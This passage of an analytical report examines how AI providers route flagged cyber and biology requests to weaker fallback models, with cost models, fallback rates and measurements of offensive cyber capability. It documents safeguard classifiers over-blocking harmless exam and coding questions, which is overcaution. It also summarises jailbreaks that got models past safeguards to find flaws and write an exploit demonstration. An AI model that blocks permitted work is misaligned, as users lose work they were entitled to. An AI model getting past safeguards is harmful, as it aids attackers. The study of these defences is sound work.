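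The engineer's exploit request would still go to Opus 4.8 from any of these models. Opus 5 and 5.5 should answer the earlier question about whether the server's source code has a flaw themselves, because Anthropic allows them to scan source code for vulnerabilities.

OpenAI appears to have moved back towards refusal. An OpenAI example for GPT-5.5, which followed GPT-5.3-Codex, shows two possible results when a user without special access asks for an exploit for a published flaw. Either the user sees a message that the chat was flagged, or the model declines to write the exploit and offers a safe defensive alternative. Davidovich and colleagues found that flagged requests to GPT-5.6 Sol were also cut off instead of being sent to another model.

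OpenAI warns that GPT-6 Astra's safety checks can slow, pause or stop legitimate work, but it does not list handing the work to a weaker model as a possible result. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* describes a similar process for ChatGPT, Codex and the API, where an answer either continues after an extra check or may not appear. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the public version handles defensive tasks such as reviewing code for security, while OpenAI blocks exploit creation. On this evidence, Astra would refuse the engineer's request instead of rerouting it.

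For API models rated High or Critical, OpenAI can also temporarily suspend a customer's access to the model if the customer's traffic looks suspicious enough (*Cybersecurity checks*). If the customer has not given each of its own users a separate identifier, the whole organisation can lose access.

Astra has another monitor that checks for actions the model takes without permission. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) also reports that when this monitor pauses a task, people using ChatGPT or Codex may be able to review the action and continue, while tasks in the API stop. That review deals with misalignment, so the engineer cannot use it to get around a misuse block.

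### How often fallback happens

At launch, Anthropic reported that fewer than 5 per cent of Fable 5 sessions involved any fallback. According to the model's system card, fallback occurred in 20.9 per cent of trials on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that coding agents carry out by typing commands.

Davidovich and colleagues found an even higher rate. They ran 12 coding agents on 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, with three attempts at each task under each of three levels of security restriction, for a total of 801 trials per agent. They left Fable 5's fallback on, as companies normally would, and recorded which model answered each request. Opus 4.8 answered at least one request in 27.6 per cent of the trials, and 29.9 per cent of all requests.

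The trials divide into three groups:

- Fable 5 answered every request in 72.4 per cent.
- Both models contributed in 14.7 per cent.
- Opus 4.8 answered every request in 12.9 per cent.

In the last group, the user had asked for Fable 5 but received none of its work. Opus 4.8's share of requests is larger than the share of trials that used it, so those trials must have involved more requests than average. This is consistent with fallback affecting longer tasks more often, although switching to a weaker model could also make a task longer.

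The 27.6 per cent can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 20.9 per cent, because Davidovich and colleagues ran two-thirds of their trials under added restrictions, such as limited internet access, and Anthropic may have used different software or settings. Both figures are still several times the rate for ordinary sessions.

One reason is that a coding agent makes many requests in a single trial, each of which a classifier could flag. If every request had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of a flag (an invented figure), the chance of at least one flag in n requests would be:

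1 − 0.995ⁿ

That gives 0.5 per cent for a single question and about 22 per cent for a task with 50 requests. An agent also reads files and program output as it works, and the classifiers check these too.

A task's subject probably matters more than its length. Terminal-Bench includes tasks on recovering the password of an archive, breaking an old cipher and designing proteins, subjects that rarely come up in requests for help with an email or a spreadsheet. Davidovich and colleagues counted outright refusals and security warnings separately from fallbacks, and found that these refusals and warnings were concentrated on a few subjects. All 98 affected trials, across five models, came from 16 of the 89 tasks, and four tasks accounted for nearly half of them. If flags depended only on length, they would be spread fairly evenly over the long tasks.

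How often fallback happens therefore depends heavily on who is using the model. A security engineer could see it every day while most users never do, and the average over all sessions would still be below 5 per cent.

Fallback kept most of the Fable 5 trials going. Refusals ended 7 of Fable 5's 801 trials, compared with 18 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 39 for Opus 5, whose flagged requests ended in refusal in this test. Codex, OpenAI's coding program, reconnected automatically after security flags, and 25 of Sol's 43 flagged trials finished. The same task could be flagged on one attempt and pass on another, so flagging was partly a matter of chance. The models also had different classifiers, so fallback may explain only part of the difference.

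### What happens to measured capability

When Anthropic set Fable 5 to block flagged requests without sending them to Opus 4.8, the model made no progress on the company's cyber evaluations. The underlying model was highly capable at these tasks, so the classifiers that flag requests accounted for the whole drop. When Opus 4.8 handles the flagged requests instead, the system performs about as well as Opus 4.8. Nobody tried to evade the classifiers in these evaluations, so the results apply only to people who don't try to evade them.

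Fallback has much less effect on an average over many kinds of task. If f is the share of tasks that the fallback model handles, and the flagged tasks are about as hard as the others, then approximately:

average score = (1 − f) × primary score + f × fallback score

Suppose the primary model completes 80 per cent of tasks, the fallback model completes 60 per cent, and one task in five goes to the fallback. The average falls by only four percentage points, to 76 per cent, but a user whose tasks were all flagged would see a drop of 20 points. Davidovich and colleagues therefore present their Fable 5 scores as results for the system with its fallback, Opus 4.8, and report the share of requests that the fallback answered.

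A task that switches models partway through is harder to classify. Fable 5 may have planned the task and written some of the code before a classifier flags it, and Opus 4.8 can use that work from the conversation. The two models together could do better than Opus 4.8 alone. The classifiers often flag exploit-writing only after many turns, so Opus 4.8 can have a lot of earlier work to build on.

### Both designs depend on the classifier

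Fallback only affects requests that the classifier flags. In Anthropic's API, a flagged request is refused unless the developer has set a fallback, in which case Opus 4.8 answers it. A harmful request that the classifier misses reaches Fable 5 with or without a fallback.

The comparison can be written with the quantities used earlier for uplift. Let m be the share of harmful requests that the classifier misses, and suppose that a person who meets a refusal turns to whatever else is available. The chances of reaching the harmful goal are then:

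with refusal: m × p(primary) + (1 − m) × p(baseline)

with fallback: m × p(primary) + (1 − m) × p(fallback)

The first term is the same in both lines, so the designs differ by (1 − m) × [p(fallback) − p(baseline)], which is the extra help the weaker model gives to people whose requests the classifier has caught.

In an invented example, a malicious user has a 50 per cent chance of succeeding with the primary model, 20 per cent with the fallback model and 15 per cent with other tools after a refusal. If the classifier misses 10 per cent of harmful requests, the user's overall chance of success is 18.5 per cent with refusal and 23 per cent with fallback. If it misses 40 per cent, the chances are 29 and 32 per cent. Improving the classifier therefore lowers the risk by about 10 points under either design, while choosing refusal over fallback lowers it by three to five. The calculation leaves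 out repeated attempts and the primary model's own refusals, but these apply to both designs.

OpenAI's tests for GPT-5.3-Codex depend on the same reasoning. Its red-teamers tested a version of the monitor that blocked flagged exchanges, although the released system rerouted some of them. In one campaign, they spent 2,151 hours looking for gaps and found 132 exchanges that the monitor should have blocked but didn't. The UK AI Security Institute also developed a universal jailbreak in about ten hours. These results apply equally to rerouting, because in each case the attacker avoided the flag that would have triggered it.

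How long a switch lasts complicates the comparison. When OpenAI moved a whole account to GPT-5.2, later requests went to the weaker model whether or not the monitor would have flagged them. This gives some protection against misuse the monitor misses, but harmless requests from the same account also get weaker answers. Anthropic's switch gives less of this protection because the user can return to Fable 5 or start a new conversation.

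The fallback model may also be easier to jailbreak. Anthropic's automated attacker succeeded far more often against Opus 4.8 than against Fable 5. An attacker who gets past Opus 4.8's safeguards gains only that model's abilities, but an estimate of p(fallback) that assumes Opus 4.8 will refuse everything dangerous would be too low.

A provider that sends flagged requests to a less capable model may also choose a stricter threshold for flagging. Users usually mind a weaker answer less than a refusal, so the provider can flag more requests and miss fewer harmful ones. In Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, Dianne Penn of Anthropic describes the company as "deliberately more conservative" at launch, so some legitimate scientific and security work went to Opus 4.8. Fallback can reduce missed harmful requests indirectly if it makes a stricter threshold acceptable, but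 a provider willing to refuse as many requests would get the same reduction.

### When the safer model is the stronger one

Rerouting for safety can also send people to a more capable model. In September 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would pass some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model like GPT-5-thinking, whichever model the user had selected. OpenAI said it chose reasoning models because they follow safety guidelines more consistently and are harder to manipulate. The switch was temporary and applied to individual messages.

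The system resembles cyber fallback in that software detects a sensitive subject and changes the model, but it switches to a model that considers the conversation more carefully instead of a weaker one. A person in distress may come to harm if the model misses a warning sign or agrees with a dangerous idea, and a more careful model should make fewer such mistakes. A weaker model is safer only when the harm depends on a competent answer, as it does with an exploit request.

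## When a weaker answer is better than a refusal

Answering with a weaker model instead of refusing gives more help to both malicious and harmless users. Whether the benefit to harmless users outweighs the help to malicious ones depends on how likely the request is to be harmful and on what the weaker model can do. A simple expected-loss calculation, with figures invented for this comparison, illustrates how these two factors combine. It does not describe any developer's method.

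### The expected cost of each response

Let p be the chance that a request is harmful. The calculation needs four other quantities, all in the same arbitrary unit:

- Hs: the harm if the primary model, the stronger one, answers a harmful request
- Hw: the harm if the fallback model, the weaker one, answers it
- Cr: the cost to a harmless user of a refusal
- Cf: the cost to a harmless user of getting the fallback model's answer instead of the primary model's

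A full answer costs a harmless user nothing, and a refusal gives a malicious user nothing. The expected costs are therefore:

full answer: p × Hs

fallback: p × Hw + (1 − p) × Cf

refusal: (1 − p) × Cr

The provider should choose whichever is lowest. The results are easiest to read in odds, p/(1 − p), which is the number of harmful requests for each harmless one:

- Fallback beats a full answer when p/(1 − p) > Cf/(Hs − Hw).
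- Refusal beats fallback when p/(1 − p) > (Cr − Cf)/Hw.
- Refusal beats a full answer when p/(1 − p) > Cr/Hs.

Suppose that Hs is 1,000, Hw is 100, Cr is 1 and Cf is 0.2. Fallback is then better than a full answer once the odds of misuse reach 0.2/900, or 1 to 4,500. Refusal is better than fallback once they reach 0.8/100, or 1 to 125. A provider that could only answer in full or refuse would start refusing at 1 to 1,000.

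The table gives the total cost per harmless request at four different odds:

| Harmful to harmless requests | Full answer | Fallback | Refusal | Lowest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 1 | Full answer |
| 1 to 2,000 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1 | Fallback |
| 1 to 500 | 2.00 | 0.40 | 1 | Fallback |
| 1 to 50 | 20.00 | 2.20 | 1 | Refusal |

Without fallback, the provider would answer the requests at 1 to 2,000 in full and refuse those at 1 to 500. With fallback, it sends both to the weaker model. Fallback therefore makes the system stricter with requests that are very probably harmless and more lenient with those that look somewhat suspicious.

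### How much weaker the fallback model has to be

Now suppose the fallback model can do nearly as much harm as the primary model, so that Hw is 900. Fallback beats a full answer only once the odds reach 1 to 500, but refusal already beats fallback at 1 to 1,125, so fallback is never the best choice. The provider should answer in full up to odds of 1 to 1,000 and refuse at higher odds.

In general, fallback is best for some requests only if:

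Cf/Cr < 1 − Hw/Hs

The left side is a harmless user's loss from fallback as a fraction of their loss from a refusal. The right side is the fraction of the harm that switching to the weaker model prevents. Fallback is the best choice for some requests in the first example, where 0.2 is less than 0.9, but for none in the second, where 0.2 is more than 0.1. With these losses to users, fallback is the best choice for some requests only if Hw is below 800.

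Falling back to a weaker model is better than both a full answer and a refusal only if harmful projects depend on the extra capability more than harmless ones do. Suppose instead that the weaker model is 30 per cent less useful to everyone. Harmless users then lose 30 per cent of what a refusal would take from them, and malicious users can do 30 per cent less harm. Because the benefit and the harm shrink by the same proportion, either a full answer or a refusal will be at least as good as the weaker one.

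A weaker model's answer is plausibly better than a refusal for biology questions from the general public. Both the weaker and the stronger model can probably explain a blood test, while someone developing a weapon would need help with a long and difficult project. This is less plausible for an engineer who wants a working exploit to test a patch, because an intruder needs the same exploit. If the weaker model can't write it, the engineer loses most of the answer's value, and if it can, the intruder gets it too.

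Protein design may be a similar case. Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores on a protein-design test of 85.1 per cent for Mythos 5.2, which is available only to vetted users, and 82.6 per cent for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. When two models are this close, switching users to the weaker one would not much hinder either honest or malicious designers. But these scores don't measure harm, and estimating Hw requires studies of uplift.

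### Why only added harm counts

The calculation sets the harm from a refusal to zero, but someone who is refused can look for help elsewhere. It is therefore correct only if Hs and Hw measure added harm, meaning harm beyond what that person could do after being refused. The definition of uplift uses the same subtraction.

Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software, became public in December 2021. Anthropic uses it as an example in its draft scale for rating jailbreaks. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw just before then would have been severe, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would rate zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

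The most obvious alternative for someone whom Fable 5 refuses is the fallback model itself. People who use Fable 5 in Anthropic's apps can also choose an Opus model directly. If Opus 4.8 answers the same question, the refusal prevents none of the harm that Opus 4.8 can do, and Hw is close to zero.

This can reverse the result. In the second example, the primary model could cause 1,000 units of harm and the fallback model 900, and a provider using those figures would never choose fallback. But if anyone can use the fallback model directly, a full answer adds only 100 units of harm and fallback adds none. Fallback still beats a full answer at odds of 1 to 500 or higher, because the difference between the models is still 100. Refusal now never beats fallback, because it is worse for harmless users and prevents no more harm.

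Refusing therefore protects people only if the weaker model has safeguards too, as Opus 4.8 does. Even then, other companies' models may be available, so Hw should count only what the fallback model adds beyond what those models already provide.

At Fable 5's launch, Axios reported that Opus 4.8 lacked the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests it would receive. This amounts to assuming that Hw is far below Hs. Anthropic's tests soon suggested otherwise for at least one set of requests.

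Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, three days after the release. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code that demonstrated how to exploit a flaw. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, and since Anthropic could not reliably check nationality right away, it suspended access for everyone.

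Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Opus 4.8 found the same flaws, as did two models from other developers, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7. Every model Anthropic tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration. If those results are right, Hs and Hw, measured as added harm, were about equal and close to zero for these requests, so the calculation would favour answering them in full.

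Anthropic nevertheless worked with the government on a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could do the work anyway, so the change seems to have added little protection for these tasks. Its wider value depends on whether it also stops people from getting Fable 5 to do things that weaker models can't.

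### Unknown odds and attackers who adapt

The calculation also assumes that the provider knows p, that the classifier stays the same and that attackers do not adapt. In practice, a classifier produces a score, and converting that score into odds of 1 to 4,500 or 1 to 125 would require a great many examples of a rare event.

The size of the harm is just as uncertain. If Hs and Hw were both ten times larger, fallback would become better than a full answer at odds of 1 to 45,000 instead of 1 to 4,500, and refusal would become better than fallback at 1 to 1,250 instead of 1 to 125. Whether fallback is worth using at all would not change, because that depends only on the ratio of the harms. A provider may therefore be able to tell that fallback is worthwhile without knowing the odds at which to start using it.

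Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) warns that sophisticated attackers make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. Once a provider starts to fully answer one type of innocent-looking request, more attackers will phrase their requests that way, which raises p for that type. Both a refusal and a visible switch of models show attackers that the classifier has flagged their request, so they can try a different wording.

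### The safety margin

Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to flag some requests that are probably harmless, and calls these requests the safety margin. A request has to look very clearly safe to avoid being flagged. Anthropic made the safety margin for cybersecurity requests much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that this would frustrate users.

In the first example, fallback justifies a margin of this kind. Requests with odds of misuse between 1 to 4,500 and 1 to 1,000 are suspicious enough to send to a weaker model, because a harmless user then loses only 0.2. If these requests were refused instead, harmless users would lose more than the refusals saved.

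The margin also helps against attackers who adapt, which the calculation does not account for. According to Anthropic, many jailbreaks unlock only one specific behaviour. If the classifier flags only clearly harmful requests, a small mistake lets something harmful through, but with a wide margin the same mistake may release only a harmless answer. Anthropic put the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by the end of June, including the one from Amazon, in this minor category.

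With a larger margin, a classifier wrongly flags more ordinary work. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier it trained after the Amazon report flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The engineer's request to fix a simple error in the server code could therefore go to Opus 4.8, even though Anthropic classes such work as benign.

### Harmless requests flagged at launch

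The margin was widest in biology. Anthropic intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, and expected many false positives.

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small independent test, put 120 harmless multiple-choice questions to Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. The questions came from MMLU, a widely used collection of exam questions, with 15 from each of eight subjects.

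| Subject | Questions that Fable 5's classifiers blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 of 15 |
| Philosophy | 0 of 15 |
| Econometrics | 0 of 15 |

The classifiers blocked 43 questions, or 36 per cent, including one about natural selection in giraffes and one about which senses depend on chemicals. With only 15 questions per subject, chance could explain the difference in block rates between high-school biology and virology, but not the difference between biology and mathematics. The test has not been reviewed, and Anthropic has since changed the classifier.

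Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions. The results don't include how often the models were right, but a model this capable should answer most exam questions correctly. For a student, Cf would be close to zero here and Cr would be the loss of the whole answer. The test ran through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program, where each block appeared as an error instead of triggering a fallback. When several agents work together, such an error can stop the whole job.

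Cybersecurity researchers complained too. Valentina Palmiotti of IBM's X-Force security team said in the TechCrunch article *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026) that Fable 5 rejected "any request that could be tangentially cyber related", even a request to read a blog post. The 15 computer-security exam questions all got through, so the subject alone did not trigger the classifier. Attack code quoted in the post may have triggered it.

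*It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026) describes further complaints from customers whose harmless questions Fable 5 refused to answer. Such reports show that the errors happened, but not how often, because people rarely post about requests that work.

An Anthropic spokesperson also told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives for a time, as the company adjusted its classifiers to new threats.

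### What fallback costs on longer tasks

Exam questions are easy for both models. Comparing Fable with Mythos, the same model with fewer safeguards, gives some idea of how much the safeguards lower performance on harder work. *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's announcement of the September 2026 versions, reports that Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 per cent and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of coding tasks. Opus models completed the tasks on which Fable 5.1's safeguards intervened.

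Most of that loss of about five points presumably fell on the tasks that were switched to another model. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, tasks on which the safeguards intervened scored zero, so an intervention there lowered the score as much as a refusal would have.

The loss in performance can also be very small. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 per cent on a set of scientific research tasks and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 per cent. That difference is well within the margin of error that Anthropic gave for the same test in September.

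Outside testers have to do extra work to measure how much performance drops when a weaker model answers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that Claude Code recorded the switch from Fable 5 to the weaker Opus 4.8 in a separate log entry instead of in the answer. Testers who did not search the logs would have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work.

### The case for releasing early

Anthropic defends the broad biology classifier by arguing that making it more precise before launch would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months for everybody, including the many people who never ask about biology. It accepted the false positives because its tests indicated that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and because the harm could be catastrophic.

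The argument is reasonable for most users. Even biologists could still use Opus, so a fallback left them roughly where they had been before the launch, without the improvement that other users received. An error is worse than a fallback in this respect, because it interrupts work that Opus would have completed.

However, Anthropic's argument supports a broad classifier more than it supports fallback. Anthropic could also have released Fable 5 early by refusing biology questions and telling users to ask Opus instead. Fallback saves users that step, which matters most in long tasks that run without supervision. An early release gives attackers earlier access, so the argument depends on the broad classifier being able to withstand their attacks.

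### The August 2026 biology update

On 7 August, Anthropic introduced a more precise classifier. The company had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, then retrained the classifier after getting comments from internal and external experts. In its own tests, Anthropic found about 85 per cent fewer biology-related fallbacks across its products.

The calculation shows why a more precise classifier can help so much. Suppose that biology requests include 50 harmful ones for every 100,000 harmless ones, and that the classifier can recognise only that a request is about biology. With the costs from the first example, the odds of 1 to 2,000 favour fallback for all of them. The total cost is:

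50 × 100 + 100,000 × 0.2 = 25,000

A better classifier might separate 90,000 harmless everyday questions, with two harmful ones among them, from 10,000 harmless research questions, with the other 48. The provider should then answer the everyday questions in full and keep using fallback for research. The total cost becomes:

2 × 1,000 + 48 × 100 + 10,000 × 0.2 = 8,800

The loss to harmless users falls from 20,000 to 2,000, while the harm rises from 5,000 to 6,800. On these figures, the change is clearly worthwhile despite the added harm. Whether Anthropic's update had a similar effect depends on how many harmful requests now get through. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would still "generally" trigger on harmful and dual-use research content, but a measured false-negative rate would be more informative.

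Anthropic has also described the 85 per cent figure in two ways. In August, it said biology-related fallbacks had fallen by that much. In September, it made the narrower claim that the fall was in flags on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Without the original rate, readers can't work out from either claim what share of harmless biology requests the classifier still flags.

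The improvement mainly helps people who ask about symptoms, lab results or schoolwork, and healthcare professionals with clinical questions. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5 after the update. Anthropic said Fable 5 was therefore not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

These scientists may be giving up a lot. Anthropic reports that nearly half of the proteins Mythos 5.1 designed to bind to 12 chosen targets worked in laboratory tests, while the typical rate in the field is 10 to 15 per cent. Anthropic selected and published these results, but outside laboratories ran the tests.

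Later versions have reduced the number of flags further. Anthropic expected Claude Code users to see about 60 per cent fewer interventions per session from the cyber safeguards with Fable 5.1. Part of that reduction came from Anthropic's decision to let the model look for software flaws, so the engineer can now ask Fable 5.1 whether the server code has one. In November, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that Fable 5.2 blocked 55 per cent fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic considered its safeguards as strong as before.

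More precise classifiers will probably help professional biologists less than other users, because biologists' legitimate work can be dual use. For example, making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic is therefore relying on user verification to give these scientists fuller access.

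## What weaker models can already do in cyberattacks

Falling back to a weaker model makes a cyberattack less likely to succeed only if that model is worse at attacking than the primary model. In June 2026, the dispute that took Fable 5 offline for almost three weeks led to an unplanned test of that difference.

### The Amazon report

*How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*, a Financial Express article that draws on several other outlets, reports that Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write one demonstration exploit, and that Amazon then went to senior US officials two days after the model's release.

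Officials then pressed Anthropic to withdraw the model. By one account, they spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade the company, but a source familiar with Anthropic's position said the company had 90 minutes. Anthropic received an export-control directive at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. The directive covered even the company's foreign employees, and it led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

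The government's case is hard to assess. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the letter gave no details of the national security concern, and officials had presented their evidence of a bypass only verbally. Semafor reported that officials also suspected that a group linked to China had already used the same bypass, but the basis for that suspicion was unclear. Anthropic replied that the White House had never raised Chinese access with it.

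The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with the retrained classifier. Anthropic says that Amazon's technique still works in fewer than 1 per cent of cases, and that the information the model gives in those cases may be too limited to help an attacker. It also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

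Anthropic gave no figure for the extra false positives that the new classifier causes in routine coding.

### Two readings of Anthropic's tests

Anthropic gave Amazon's tasks to other models. Opus 4.8 and two competitors' models found the same flaws, and all eight models that Anthropic names could write the exploit demonstration.

Anthropic concludes that the bypass gave attackers little extra help. But the same tests suggest that weaker models already help attackers considerably, since even the small Claude Haiku 4.5 could write a demonstration exploit for a real flaw.

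Both conclusions can be true, because a model can add a small uplift to a high baseline. The disagreement is over whether the uplift or the baseline matters. A company deciding whether to keep one model on sale will look at the uplift, while a government worried about the number of successful attacks has reason to care about the baseline as well.

Anthropic ran these tests itself while its newest product was off the market, and its post does not say how many attempts each model needed. The tasks were also easy, involving flaws that Anthropic described on 12 June as minor, relatively simple and already known. Success on them doesn't show how Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 compare on difficult work, or whether the bypass could have unlocked anything harder than what Amazon reported.

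### The gap on harder tasks

Harder tests do separate the models. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5, scores far ahead of Opus 4.8 on tasks such as exploit development. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by a research organisation, lists scores on CyScenarioBench, a set of tasks built by the security company Irregular that a model has to complete from beginning to end:

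| Model | Share of runs completed |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 36.7% |
| Mythos Preview | 29.2% |
| Opus 4.8 | 16.6% |

Opus 4.8 completes about 45 per cent as many runs as Mythos 5. If harm were proportional to completed runs, switching from Mythos 5 to Opus 4.8 would prevent about 55 per cent of it. By the comparison in the previous section, fallback would be the best response to some requests only if the loss to harmless users were less than about 55 per cent of the loss from a refusal. Harm is unlikely to be exactly proportional to completed runs, and this estimate ignores what other companies' models can do. Even so, Opus 4.8 completes far too many runs to be considered harmless and far too few to be considered as dangerous as Mythos 5.

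The size of the gap depends on the kind of work. Epoch AI separates finding a flaw from developing an exploit for it. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, into an index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. The 90 per cent confidence interval is 3 to 13 months, so the model was clearly ahead, but the size of its lead is uncertain. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend.

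The evidence on finding flaws is more mixed. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142 per cent above the 2025 level that month and 262 per cent above it in May. A much better model could explain the increase, but Anthropic had also offered partners up to $100 million in credits to search their code, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much use.

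Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a widely used and heavily audited program, and raised four false alarms. Curl's maintainers had already scanned the code with other AI tools. Epoch AI concludes that the model's advantage in this work may be mostly that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious.

Opus 5, released after Fable 5, fits the same pattern. In its system card, Anthropic rates Opus 5 above Opus 4.8 but below Mythos 5 in cybersecurity, mostly because it is weaker at exploitation. SecurityWeek reports that Opus 5 finds flaws at nearly the same rate as Mythos 5 but is well behind at turning them into working exploits. Anthropic attributes this difference partly to how it trained Opus 5. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5.1, from September, substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost all of its cyber tests.

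A weaker model will often find a flaw in the engineer's server code nearly as well as a stronger one, so switching to it for that request barely hinders the engineer but also adds little protection. The switch makes a real difference for exploit requests, where it hinders the engineer as much as an intruder.

### A simulated network attack

Most attacks take more than one exploit. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network of about 20 machines to test whether a model can carry out a whole attack by itself. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

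AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps of a simulated network attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 and never finished. A month later AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, according to Shah (2026) in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. It also completed an attack on a second simulated network, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

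The practical gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview depends on who is using them. A novice who cannot continue when the model gets stuck gains nothing from half an attack, so the relevant difference is that Opus 4.6 never finishes and Mythos Preview finishes three times in ten. A professional can take over where the model stops, so Opus 4.6 already does a good part of the work for them, and Mythos Preview completes six more steps on average.

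The simulated network was also easier to attack than a well-run real one. It had no active defenders or defensive software, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore claims only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks after someone has given it access.

Attackers can partly make up for a weaker model by paying for more tokens. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of research that rates models by how long human experts need for the same tasks, reports a larger effect for GPT-5.3-Codex. The model succeeded half the time on tasks that take experts about 3.1 hours. When the researchers reran its failures with a budget of 10 million tokens, that figure rose to 10.5 hours. Comparing models at one fixed budget can therefore understate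 what an older model could do for an attacker willing to spend more.

### Finding Mythos's flaws with small models

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it published examples of flaws the model had found, including a 17-year-old one in the FreeBSD operating system and a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, a related system. Stanislav Fort of AISLE, which sells AI security tools, tested whether cheaper models could also find these flaws. AISLE would benefit if they could, because its business depends on customers not needing Mythos.

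In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort reports that eight inexpensive models, most of them open-weight, all found the FreeBSD flaw when given the part of the code that contained it. The smallest uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost 11 cents per million tokens.

The OpenBSD flaw was harder. GPT-OSS-120b, a small open-weight model, worked out the whole problem and proposed essentially the right fix, while Kimi K2 worked out part of it. Qwen3 32B, which had done well on FreeBSD, wrongly classified the OpenBSD code as safe. Fort calls the frontier "jagged" because no model is best at every security task.

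After a reader's challenge, Fort also tested whether six of the models could recognise the FreeBSD code after its repair. Each model saw both versions three times:

| Version of the code | Times a model reported a flaw |
|---|---|
| Original, with the flaw | 18 of 18 |
| Repaired | 12 of 18 |

Only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time. The other models' perfect record on the original code means much less given these false alarms. If one function in 1,000 contained a flaw (an invented figure), a model that flagged every flawed function and two-thirds of the sound ones would report 667 functions to find one real flaw. The false-alarm rate on ordinary code is probably lower, since the repaired function closely resembles the flawed one, but someone would still have to sort the real flaws from the false alarms.

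The main objection to AISLE's tests is that they gave models the relevant code, when finding that code is much of the work. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that public discussion went well beyond what the tests had shown. Nobody had shown that a cheap model could reproduce Mythos's findings by searching a large codebase. Fort himself had described the tests as narrow probes that assume another system has already isolated the relevant code. He also noted that none of the models found Mythos's solution to a practical obstacle in exploiting the FreeBSD flaw. Several suggested alternatives, which he did not test.

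AISLE's *System Over Model* describes a harder follow-up, in which a simple program used small models to scan an entire codebase without being told where to look. The program found the FreeBSD flaw in repeated tests, again with models as small as 3.6 billion active parameters. It also found new flaws that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed.

For finding flaws, this answers much of the objection. AISLE's specialists contributed some of the skill by designing the program, but AISLE also released it for anyone to use. A novice with that program and a small model now starts ahead of one with only the model. Neither set of tests shows a small model carrying out an attack, which is where Mythos has its clearest lead.

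### Real attacks with older models

Attackers were already using AI before the strongest models became available. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which attackers used Claude to automate 80 to 90 per cent of their operations. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* lists this campaign as the first documented large-scale case of its kind. The paper also notes that the 2026 International AI Safety Report identifies cybersecurity as the field with the strongest evidence of real-world harm from AI.

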